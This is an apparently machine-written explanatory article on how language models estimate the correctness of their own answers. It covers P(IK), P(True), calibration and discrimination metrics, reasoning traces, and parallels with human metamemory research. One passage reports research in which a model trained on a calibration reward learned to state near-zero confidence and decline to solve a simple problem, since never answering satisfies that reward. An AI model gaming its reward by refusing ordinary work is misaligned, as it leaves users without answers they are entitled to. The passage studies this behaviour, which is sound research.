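# Predicting and judging correctness in language models that reason before they answer

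## Two questions a model can be asked about its own answers

A large language model answers a question by writing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It produces an answer even when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, and its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. Developers who use these models therefore also want an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. A program can use that estimate to send a hard question to a stronger model, look up information before answering, or decline to answer.

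There are two ways to ask a model about its own correctness. Before it answers a trivia question such as "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", one can ask, "Will you get this right?" This asks for a *prediction of correctness*, an estimate of whether the model will answer the question correctly, made without reference to a particular answer. Or one can let the model answer, show it the answer "Idaho", and ask, "Is this answer right?" This asks for a *judgement of correctness*, an estimate of whether one particular answer is correct.

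Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, put both requests to two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first prompt shows the model only the problem, asks for a percentage and adds "Do not solve it at all". The model then solves the problem, and a final prompt shows it the problem and its answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. A probability or verbal rating that a model writes out like this is its *stated confidence*.

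### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction for language models and named each side in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They worked at Anthropic, mainly with models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters trained only to continue text, with no further training as assistants.

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to a specific answer being correct. To obtain it, the researchers first sampled an answer from the model at temperature 1, where the model picks each token with the probability it has computed for it, so repeated attempts at a question can produce different answers. They then showed the model the question and the proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read each option's probability directly from the model's output probabilities instead of having it write a percentage.

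P(IK), for "probability that I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, estimated without showing it a proposed answer. A model trained only to continue text has no ready output for this, so Kadavath and colleagues added a value head, a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number. For each training question they sampled 30 answers and marked them. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which trains the head to predict about two thirds. Its target is therefore the *solve rate*, the share of a model's runs on a question that end in a correct answer, where a run is one complete sampled response. They also tried training the model to write its prediction in words, in steps of ten per cent, but saw no major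 gains in early experiments and kept the head. Some later work uses the name P(IK) for the measured solve rate itself; *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) computes it from 20 sampled answers per question.

A solve rate measures how often a model succeeds, but a model can succeed without knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks integers at random. The paper credits this example to Owain Evans, an AI researcher.

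A value head is closely related to a *probe*, a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally at each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results; another function can then convert the sum to a value between 0 and 1. In the strict sense of probing, the model stays fixed while the probe is trained, but Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the head. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They combined a linear probe with small trainable additions to the network, and with those additions the network could no longer answer questions. Good scores from either method are evidence that a model can be trained to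 predict its own success, but weaker evidence about what information the original model contained. With a fixed model, the concern is instead that the probe may rely on the wording of the question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* checks for this with a second classifier that uses only words and text lengths, and that classifier did little better than chance.

### Scoring a confidence estimate

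An estimate can be good in two ways that need not go together. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the estimates into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

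ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

An ECE of zero is perfect. Small differences in ECE between papers mean little because papers compute it differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of estimates into ten bins, while *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version without bins.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence estimates, so adding ten points to all of them doesn't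 change it.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the confidence:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the confidence, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three imaginary models each answer the same 100 questions and each get 60 right.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
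| A | 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 15% on 40 (6 right) | 0 | 0.875 | 0.105 |
| C | 95% on the first 60 questions, 75% on the other 40, with the same answers right as for B | 0.27 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. This case matters in practice because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, predicting the overall accuracy every time is an easy way to push ECE towards zero. Model C has the opposite fault. Its confidence picks out the doubtful answers exactly as well as B's, but only 15% of the answers it gives 75% confidence are right.

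The Brier score reflects both faults. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into three parts: uncertainty, which depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.24 for all three models; resolution, the credit for sorting answers into groups of differing accuracy; and a penalty for miscalibration. B and C both have a resolution of 0.135, but C's miscalibration penalty is slightly larger than that credit.

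### How well the two estimates worked

P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50% when the prompt contained no solved examples, but it became reasonably well calibrated with twenty. Answers with a P(True) above one half were correct substantially more often than answers in general, and this gap was wider for larger models. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for the long answers in program code and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, which would make them the hardest for it to judge.

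P(IK) did well near its training data but carried over only partly to new kinds of question. The 52-billion-parameter model, trained on questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151 on trivia questions it had not seen. On arithmetic, the same model had a higher AUROC, 0.928, but a worse Brier score, 0.194, because it ranked the questions well but gave them inaccurate probabilities, much like model C. On LAMBADA, a task of filling in a missing word at the end of a passage, it gave almost every question a low probability, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than a constant prediction of 50% would have scored. Training on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions together fixed most of these problems. On GSM8K, which neither training set contained, the broader training raised AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752.

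It was also unclear whether the head was tracking what the model itself knew or only how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, the researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it answered correctly and 0.408 on those only the other did. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model's average was therefore about six points higher on the questions it got right. This shows a little self-knowledge, but most of the estimate on these questions seems to reflect something the two models share.

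The 2022 results do not show which of the two estimates is better, because the researchers scored P(True) for each answer but P(IK) for each question, counting a question as known when more than half the samples were right. Kale scored both against the same answer. On 500 mathematics questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and its judgements had an AUROC of 0.79. On 400 logic puzzles, its judgements were worse calibrated than its predictions (an ECE of 0.47, compared with 0.34), while GPT-5.4's judgements were better calibrated than its predictions (0.29, compared with 0.48). Seeing an answer usually improved the estimates, but in one case it made them worse. The mathematics result may overstate the gain, because Kale capped the output at 450 tokens. A long solution can exceed that limit, and an answer that breaks off halfway is easy to mark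 as doubtful.

### A prediction with part of the solution in view

The 2022 finding most suggestive of later work is that P(IK) rises when relevant text precedes the question. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for the rodeo question alone and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before it, although the head had trained only on questions without such material. Articles also raised P(IK) on average across TriviaQA, and shorter ones raised it more than longer ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a shorter article.

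They ran a similar test on GSM8K, giving the model part or all of a worked solution as a hint. P(IK) generally rose as the model was given more of the solution. Wrong solutions also raised it, but less than correct ones did, and solutions to a different problem lowered it.

Unlike an article about the right subject, a complete worked solution leaves the model nothing to work out. One of the paper's examples asks how many points a school class still needs for a trip, and the full hint ends with the answer, 145. P(IK) is by definition an estimate made without reference to a proposed answer, but here the prompt contains one, and the estimate depends partly on whether the solution leading to it is sound. This makes "Will you get this right?" hard to tell apart from "Is 145 right?" The researchers sampled the wrong solutions from the same 52-billion-parameter model, keeping the attempts that ended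 in a wrong answer, so these hints were the model's own reasoning.

### Models that reason first

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to produce such text for itself, by writing a long *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before its answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced one, o1, which learned to use its trace through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics examination for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Kadavath's models had also written out their steps on GSM8K, but only because the prompt contained examples of doing so. OpenAI hid o1's raw trace and showed users a summary written by the model. Someone who asks such a model for its confidence sees a number but not all the text that came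 before it.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to answer yes or no to whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks. On mathematics, reasoning models often solved the problem in the trace and based their answer on how the attempt had gone. Moran and Whiting identified these cases with a rule-based detector that looks for signs such as mathematical notation, numbered steps and phrases that announce a solution. In the single-step coding tasks of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) set the reasoning allowance to zero, since a model could otherwise finish the whole task in a hidden trace. This ensures that the answer is a prediction, but only for a model with its reasoning switched off. Kale's instruction not to solve the problem is a weaker safeguard because it works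 only if the model follows it.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models are better calibrated than others and attributes this to the adjustments they make to their confidence while they reason. Moran and Whiting treat the same behaviour as a confound, because they wanted to know what a model can tell about its abilities without using them. How the model arrives at its confidence may not matter to a user who only needs a reliable number, but it matters to anyone who wants that number before the model works out a solution, or who wants to know whether models have any knowledge of their own limits.

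The wording of the request therefore no longer determines whether a model predicts its success or judges an answer it already has. When asked "Will you get this right?", a reasoning model may work out an answer, test it and settle on it before writing a percentage, and the percentage may then be about that answer. Turning off the reasoning trace may not fully restore the distinction, since some evidence suggests that a model can hold an answer in its activations before it writes anything.

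## What "before answering" can mean once a model reasons first

When a model answers without reasoning, its confidence comes either before or after the answer, and this position largely determines what the confidence is based on and what it measures. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) describes training examples in which the response gives a confidence of about 90% and then names George Washington as the first president of the USA. The 90% is the accuracy of the model's sampled answers to that question. Because it comes before the answer, it is based on the question alone and measures how often the model gets the question right. P(True), the model's probability that a proposed answer is correct, comes after the answer, so it can take that answer into account and applies only to it.

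When a model reasons first, these properties can vary separately, so they need separate names. The *position* of a confidence estimate is where it appears relative to the trace and the answer. Its *evidence* is the information the model had when it wrote the number, which may be the question alone, part of a trace or a finished solution. Its *target* is what the number refers to, either the solve rate or the correctness of one particular answer. A prediction and a judgement of correctness differ in their target. Position is only a clue to the target, and evidence limits how good the estimate can be.

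### The two probabilities

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, express the two states of information as two probabilities:

P(correct | question)

P(correct | question, trace, answer)

The bar in P(correct | question) means "given". This probability is the solve rate, and P(correct | question, trace, answer) is the chance that one finished run is correct, given everything in it.

A finished run's answer, such as "145", is either right or wrong, so a perfect checker would only ever report a probability of 0 or 1. For a checker with limited abilities, the probability is the share of correct runs among all the finished runs that look the same to it. Similarly, before the trace, a model that can recognise only the type of question can do no better than predict the average solve rate for that type.

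The solve rate is the average of the second probability over runs:

P(correct | question) = Σ P(trace, answer | question) × P(correct | question, trace, answer)

The sum covers every trace and answer the model could write, and weights each by how often the model writes it.

Suppose that a model's traces on some question come in two kinds. With probability 0.6 the trace is clean, and the answer is then correct 90% of the time. With probability 0.4 the trace is muddled, and the answer is correct 15% of the time. The solve rate is

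0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60

An ideal estimator that knows this much but has seen only the question reports 60% on every run. Its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An ideal estimator that has also read the trace reports 90% after a clean one and 15% after a muddled one, and its expected Brier score is

0.6 × (0.90 × 0.10) + 0.4 × (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.054 + 0.051 = 0.105

These are the scores of models A and B in the earlier table, with 100 runs on one question in place of 100 different questions. The improvement of 0.135 is the resolution of the confidence after the trace, which for an ideal estimator is simply its variance. If p is the solve rate and q is the ideal confidence after the trace, then

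p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

For an ideal estimator, the average benefit of reading the trace equals the variance of the change in confidence it produces. A variance is never negative, so reading the trace can't make such an estimator worse on average. Real models are not ideal. Kale found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgements on logic puzzles were worse calibrated than its predictions, so the model had more evidence when judging but used it badly.

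An estimator that sees only the question should give the same number whether it is predicting the model's solve rate on that question or the chance that the next run is correct. If the solve rate is p and the estimator's report s is scored against the outcome of a single run, the expected squared error is (s − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when s = p. With a solve rate of 60%, it should therefore answer 60% to both "How often do you get this right?" and "Will this next run be right?" The two answers can differ once the estimator also sees the run's reasoning. If runs with a similarly clean trace are correct 90% of the time, the ideal confidence in this answer is 90%, while the solve rate on the question is still 60%.

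### Why ideal confidence has no expected drift

The averaging argument also works partway through a trace. Let C(t) be the ideal confidence after the first t tokens. The next token sorts the runs that share those t tokens into groups, and C(t) is the average success rate of the groups, weighted by their size. So the expected value of the next confidence, given everything written so far, is the present one:

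E[C(t+1) | question, first t tokens] = C(t)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. An estimator that expects its confidence to rise has a reason to raise it now.

Adding one stage to the example shows this. Suppose 60% of traces open promisingly, and 80% of those turn out clean. The other 40% open badly, and 30% of those turn out clean. Once a trace is finished, its opening has no further effect on the answer.

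| What the estimator has read | Its confidence | Average confidence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 60% always | 60% | 0.24 |
| Question and opening | 75% in 60% of runs, 37.5% in 40% | 60% | 0.206 |
| Question and whole trace | 90% in 60% of runs, 15% in 40% | 60% | 0.105 |

An estimate made after the opening of the reasoning is still a prediction, since no answer exists yet. Its target is the solve rate among runs with the same opening. Compared with estimates made before any reasoning, the individual confidences are more spread out and the Brier score is lower, but the average confidence is the same.

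This property requires average confidence to stay level only over all runs, or over runs chosen by what they looked like at the start. It is easy to misread when runs are sorted by how they ended. In the example, the runs that end correctly finish with an average confidence of 82.5%, up from 60%, and those that end incorrectly finish at about 26%. Both groups drift even though the confidence is perfect, because the sorting uses information that the estimator did not have.

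He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test that needs no answer key. They had a separate model rate the belief expressed at the start and end of the reasoning, then fitted a straight line that uses the starting belief to predict the change in belief. For an ideal reasoner the slope is zero. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which they call entrenchment. They tested beliefs about future events, contested opinions from an online debating forum and the acceptance of academic papers, and found widespread entrenchment across models and prompts. On questions with known outcomes, entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy.

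The slope can mislead in two ways. First, it misses a drift that is the same at every level of confidence, since a model that always ends ten points higher than it began has a slope of zero. Barkan and colleagues saw a similar drift when they asked models for their confidence after each step of long programming tasks. Every Claude Sonnet model they tested became more overconfident, on average, as it went on. Second, measurement error can make an ideal reasoner seem to over-react. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that the same noisy reading enters two successive changes with opposite signs, so a reading that is too high by accident makes the belief seem to rise and then fall.

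*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the model's own probabilities for each possible answer instead of the rating model. It examines whether these probabilities satisfy the martingale condition as the model conditions on text it has generated. This is closer to the situation of a reasoning model, which receives no outside information while it writes its trace and changes its confidence only through its own reasoning.

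### Four hard cases

Position, evidence and target can disagree in at least four common situations.

| Situation | Position | Evidence | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number comes first in the visible reply, after hidden reasoning | Before the visible answer, after the trace | The question, the trace and any answer in it | This answer, if the reply goes on to give it |
| The number comes after the reasoning but before the answer line | Between trace and answer | The question and the whole trace | This answer, if the trace has settled on one |
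| The model has solved the question and estimates how a fresh run would do | After an answer | The question, a trace and an answer | The solve rate |
| The prompt tells the model not to solve the question | Before any trace or answer | The question, and whatever the model works out without writing | The solve rate, if the model complies |

**Hidden reasoning.** A user who asks for the confidence before the answer sees a percentage at the top of the reply. But if the model had already reached 145 in a hidden trace, and the reply then gives 145 as its answer, the percentage is a judgement of 145. Position therefore has to be counted from the first token the model writes, which may come long before the first token the user sees.

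Hidden reasoning has this effect only when it can reach an answer. Barkan and colleagues turned it off for short programming tasks but left it on for some models in longer tasks, where a model repairs existing software through many tool calls. A model cannot finish such a task in its hidden reasoning because it needs results from the tools. Its confidence after the first call is still a prediction, though the model may already have a plan.

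**After the reasoning, before the answer line.** In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, the model reasons to an answer, then reasons about its confidence in that answer, and then picks one of ten ratings from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Even if the formal answer line came after the rating, the rating would not be a prediction, because the model already has a definite answer when it starts to reason about its confidence.

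Some traces end before the model has settled on an answer. Suppose the model will write 145 with probability 0.7 and 155 with probability 0.3. Given the evidence in the trace, 145 is right with probability 0.8 and 155 with probability 0.1. The ideal confidence just before the answer line is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. This is a prediction of whether the model will answer correctly rather than a judgement of either candidate, though it uses nearly all the evidence a judgement would. Once the model writes its answer, the ideal confidence rises to 0.8 if the answer is 145 or falls to 0.1 if it is 155.

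**A fresh run.** A model that has just solved a question can still be uncertain about how often it solves it. Suppose that half of the questions of some type are easy for the model, with a solve rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a solve rate of 30%. The model can't tell them apart by reading them, so its ideal prediction is 60%. It now works through one of them and checks the result so thoroughly that it is certain of its answer. A correct answer is three times as likely on an easy question as on a hard one, so the chance that this question is easy rises to 75%. The ideal prediction for a fresh run, one that starts again without seeing the earlier work, is therefore

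0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.75

The model should report 100% for its answer and 75% for the fresh run. If it had instead found its answer to be wrong, it should report 0% and 37.5%. A prompt that asks only for "your confidence" doesn't specify which of these numbers the model should give.

Some methods, perhaps unintentionally, train a model to predict how often fresh runs would be correct. Finlay and colleagues describe an earlier method, COREA, in which the model states its confidence after its answer but is rewarded for matching the share of correct answers among many runs on the same question. That target makes the stated confidence a prediction, even though its position and the evidence available to the model make it look like a judgement. If 75% of runs were correct, a model that learned the task perfectly would report 75% even for an answer it knew to be right.

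The example also explains why "Will you get this right?" became hard to tell apart from "Is 145 right?" when Kadavath and colleagues placed worked solutions in the prompt. If nearly every run copies the 145 from the prompt, the solve rate is near 1 when 145 is right and near 0 when it is wrong. The two targets remain different in principle, but their values are nearly the same. They also match when a model always picks its most probable next token, because every run is then in principle identical and the solve rate can only be 0 or 1.

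A model given Kale's instruction not to solve the question may ignore it openly by writing out a solution, which a reader of the full text can catch. It may also work partway towards an answer in its activations, which leaves nothing to read. *Looking Inward* (2024) suggests that models predicting their own behaviour may simulate the response internally and report a property of it. That would explain why the models in its experiments failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model probably cannot simulate a whole story in one pass through its network. If confidence estimates work in a similar way, the instruction is more reliable for a problem with a twenty-step solution than for a trivia question with a one-word answer, because the model is less likely to finish the long solution unseen.

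### Runs on the same question

Traces may be hidden and instructions may fail, so a test that uses only the confidence estimates and the outcomes would help. AUROC, computed over repeated runs of a single question, provides one. It measures how often a correct run gets a higher estimate than an incorrect run, counting a tie as half a win. An estimate that depends only on the question is the same for every run, so every comparison is a tie and the score is exactly 0.5. If the estimates vary from run to run for reasons unrelated to the outcome, the expected score is still 0.5. A score reliably above 0.5 means that the confidence is connected to something about the particular run.

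Suppose that a model answers one question ten times.

| Outcome | Confidence reported |
|---|---|
| Correct (6 runs) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 |
| Incorrect (4 runs) | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |

Pairing each of the 6 correct runs with each of the 4 incorrect ones gives 24 pairs. Each of the five correct runs at 0.9 ties with one incorrect run and ranks above the other three, for 3.5 points each and 17.5 in total. The correct run at 0.4 ranks below one incorrect run and above three, for 3 points. The AUROC is therefore 20.5 / 24, or about 0.85. With so few runs, this could still be luck. Of the 210 ways to choose which four of the ten runs are incorrect, 7 give an AUROC at least this high, so an uninformative confidence would do as well about 3% of the time. In practice, one averages over many questions.

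An ordinary AUROC, which pools runs on all questions, does not measure whether a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and reports exactly those percentages as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its AUROC is 0.95. But on any single question, it reports the same confidence whether its answer is right or wrong.

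The mixture hides the difference because almost all pairs of a correct and an incorrect run come from different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that 99% of these pairs did, for five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. The paper measured token-level certainty, which is how strongly a model favours some next tokens over others, averaged over the response. This differs from stated confidence, but the same test applies. The best-performing measure ordered 80% of the pairs from different questions correctly, but only 58% of the pairs from the same question. Its AUROC over all pairs was 0.80, matching the figure for different questions.

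Zhou and colleagues also averaged certainty over different windows of tokens. Certainty near the start of a trace was close to chance at separating right from wrong runs of the same question, although the first thousand tokens already indicated which questions the model tended to get right. Certainty near the end did better, and certainty over the answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.63. We would expect this pattern if evidence about the question comes first and evidence about the particular solution builds up as the model writes it. The size of the effect varied a good deal, and for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, certainty averaged over the whole response gave an AUROC of only 0.53.

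A confidence score given after the answer may also fail the test. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each question from nine models and collected confidence in several ways, most of which asked the model to rate the response it had just given. A yes-or-no rating had the lowest calibration error after rescaling, 0.005, but favoured the correct response in only 52% of same-question pairs. P(True) had a higher error, 0.030, but favoured the correct response in 62% of pairs. Although the yes-or-no prompt asks the model to judge a response it has already given, the rating is barely more useful for choosing between two answers to the same question than a number written before either of them.

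A score near 0.5 therefore does not show that a number is a prediction. The model may have read its answer and missed the error, or it may report 95% every time. The test also needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues had to set aside about a third of their model-question pairs because every run of the same pair had the same outcome. Certainty's advantage in comparisons between questions shrank when they used only the remaining pairs, so part of that advantage had come from questions that the model always or never solves.

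### When the number affects the run

A score above 0.5 is easy to explain when the model states its confidence after a reasoning trace, but it needs a different explanation when the model writes the number before any reasoning, visible or hidden. A model's activations at any point depend only on the text so far, and sampling draws each later token afresh. Two runs on the same question that begin with the same number are therefore in the same state at that point, and nothing in that state determines which of them will go wrong. The number cannot contain information about its own run beyond what the question provides. If runs on the same question that begin with high numbers still succeed more often, and not by chance, then writing the number must have changed what followed.

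This is possible because the model's number becomes part of the input for the rest of its run. Suppose a model writes 90% on a random half of its runs and 30% on the other half. After writing 90%, it makes a full attempt and succeeds 70% of the time. After writing 30%, it stops early and succeeds 40% of the time. The same-question AUROC is about 0.65, even though the numbers were random. Calibration also becomes harder to define, because the solve rate now depends on the number. A well-calibrated model would need to write a percentage that matches its solve rate after writing that percentage.

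*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version that arose in training. The model states its confidence in about ten tokens before it answers. In one experiment, Li, Wu and colleagues first trained it to answer correctly, then rewarded it only for matching its confidence to its solve rate. Its responses became much shorter. Given a simple problem about parallel vectors, it wrote a confidence of 0.003 and requested more context instead of solving the problem. A model that never answers can satisfy this reward by always predicting failure. The result shows that training can link low confidence to refusal, but not that the low confidence causes the refusal, since the same training could have produced both. One could test for causation by replacing the model's stated confidence with a different number, letting the run continue and checking whether the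 solve rate changes.

Barkan and colleagues ruled out this influence in their short programming tasks by asking for the estimate and the attempt in separate prompts, so the model never saw its estimate while it worked. With reasoning switched on, separate prompts would have caused a new problem. The model could have solved the task in its hidden trace and based its confidence on that solution, and the researchers could then have scored that confidence against a different solution from a fresh run.

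## How research on human memory met the same problem

Psychologists have studied people's ratings of their own memory since the 1960s and met a similar problem. A person asked "Will you be able to remember this?" may silently try to remember it and then report how the attempt went. The rating looks like a prediction, but the person may already have an answer in mind.

In memory research, a *feeling of knowing* is a sense that one knows something one has not yet produced. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe the first experiment on it, by Hart in 1965. People tried to answer general-knowledge questions such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" For the questions they missed, they judged whether they knew the answer anyway, and then took a multiple-choice test with options such as Venus and Jupiter. According to Koriat (1993), these feelings usually predict performance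 better than chance but far from perfectly.

A *judgement of learning* is a person's rating of how likely they are to recall newly learned material later. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of people who memorise faces with names and then rate their chances of retrieving each name when they see the face again. Such a rating concerns a future test, so it resembles a prediction of correctness. *Retrospective confidence* is a person's rating of an answer they have just given, and it corresponds to a judgement of correctness.

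Some machine-learning papers borrow this vocabulary, as Kale does, and some use "judgement of learning" for a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. Psychologists call that retrospective confidence and use "judgement of learning" only for forecasts.

### Why waiting improves the forecast

Nelson and Dunlosky (1991) had people study pairs of words and rate how likely they were to recall the second word, the target, on seeing the first, the cue. People rated some pairs immediately after studying them and others several minutes later, then took a memory test. The immediate ratings were quite inaccurate, even though the material was fresh, while *Judgments of Learning at Delays* describes the delayed ratings as "nearly perfect". Psychologists call this the delayed judgement-of-learning effect.

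"Nearly perfect" refers to the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation, a measure of discrimination closely related to AUROC. One compares every item the person later recalled with every item the person later forgot:

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of comparisons in which the recalled item had the higher rating, and D is the number in which it had the lower one. A gamma of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Without ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Gamma ignores ties, while AUROC counts each as half correct.

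The delay helps only when people see the cue alone, not when they see both words. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2008) describes ratings in the delayed, cue-only condition as far superior to those in the other conditions.

*A Bayesian Inference Model for Metamemory* summarises an explanation proposed by Spellman and Bjork (1992). After a delay, people first try to retrieve the target from long-term memory, then give a high rating if it comes easily and a low one if it doesn't. This also explains why the target must be out of sight, since people can't test whether they remember a word while they are reading it. Immediately after study, the target is still in short-term memory and comes to mind whether or not the person will know it later.

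Suppose someone studies ten pairs, waits, and then rates each pair only by whether its target comes to mind.

| Silent attempt | Rating | Pairs | Recalled on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target comes to mind | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Nothing comes | 20% | 5 | 1 |

Five recalled pairs and five forgotten ones give 25 comparisons. The recalled pair has the higher rating in 16, the lower rating in 1, and ties in 8. Gamma is 15/17, or about 0.88, although this person has no insight beyond noticing whether a word came to mind. Had the person rated the pairs immediately after study, all ten targets might have come to mind and received the same rating. Every comparison would then be a tie, and the ratings would not distinguish recalled pairs from forgotten ones.

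If short-term memory makes immediate ratings less accurate, clearing it should improve them without a long wait. *A Review of Judgments of Learning and Executive Functions in Spaced Learning* describes a test of this by Bui and colleagues, who put secondary tasks, such as mathematics problems, between studying a pair and rating it. Immediate and delayed ratings were comparably accurate only when these tasks were demanding enough, which fits the explanation well. Hughes and Thomas (2022) argue in *When Memory and Metamemory Align* that a delay encourages people to rely on what they can retrieve from long-term memory, which is usually the best cue to what they will remember later.

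*Judgments of Learning at Delays* notes that immediate ratings typically fall in the middle of the scale, while more than half of delayed ratings fall at its ends, as one would expect if people were reporting success or failure. However, a person who uses mainly the two ends of the scale produces many ties, which gamma drops, so some of the improvement could come from how people use the scale. In the invented example, gamma is 0.88 but AUROC is only 0.80, equivalent to a gamma of 0.60 without ties. Scale use is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* reports that delayed cue-only ratings are also better calibrated. Someone who moved their ratings to the extremes without knowing any more would usually become worse calibrated.

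Spellman and Bjork also pointed out that retrieving a word is practice. Targets that come to mind during the rating become easier to recall on the test, but the others get no such help. The forecast therefore partly makes itself true, much as a confidence number at the start of a model's run can affect the rest of the run. The size of this effect is unsettled. *The effect of delayed judgments of learning on retention* (2021) calls the evidence that delayed ratings improve learning mixed. It considers one possible reason, the truncated search hypothesis, which holds that people sometimes make the rating without fully trying to retrieve the target.

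### Bringing the silent attempt into the open

Nelson, Narens and Dunlosky (2004), in *A Revised Methodology for Research on Metamemory*, made the supposed silent step observable by asking people to recall the target just before each rating. Researchers can then sort the items by whether this first recall succeeded and measure the accuracy of the ratings separately for each group of comparisons. The overall gamma is a weighted average of the separate ones:

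γ = Σ w_k γ_k

Here w_k is the share of all untied comparisons that belong to group k. In the invented example, all 17 untied comparisons are between a pair whose target came to mind and one whose target did not, and comparisons within either row of the table are all ties. The overall figure is high even though the person cannot tell which of the five retrieved words they will still remember later. Pooled AUROC scores for language models can mislead in the same way when most comparisons are between easy and hard questions.

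Asking people to recall an answer before they rate their memory makes them attempt recall when they might not have done so otherwise. Accurate ratings after such a request therefore do not prove that people attempt recall when nobody asks. The same limitation applies when an experimenter has a model solve a problem before asking it for a prediction.

If a delayed judgement of learning is a reaction to a silently retrieved answer, it should resemble confidence in a spoken one. Dougherty, Scheck and colleagues compared judgements of learning with retrospective confidence in *Using the past to predict the future*, including how accurately each predicted future recall. Their results suggest that both depend on how retrievable the answer is. The two ratings still have different targets, since a person can be certain that a word is right today and doubt that they will remember it next week.

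### Knowing before finding the answer

Some predictions seem too fast for this explanation. Game show contestants, for example, may press the buzzer before they have an answer ready, trusting that it will come. Reder (1987) studied this kind of decision with general-knowledge questions. According to Paynter and colleagues, people could decide whether they were likely to know an answer considerably faster than they could begin to say it. Reder proposed that people use the familiarity of the question's features to decide whether to search their memory.

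The speed alone doesn't prove this. Before starting to answer, a person has to find the word and prepare to say it, so they might already have found the answer when they made the decision. To rule that out, researchers have to change how familiar the question is without changing whether the person knows the answer.

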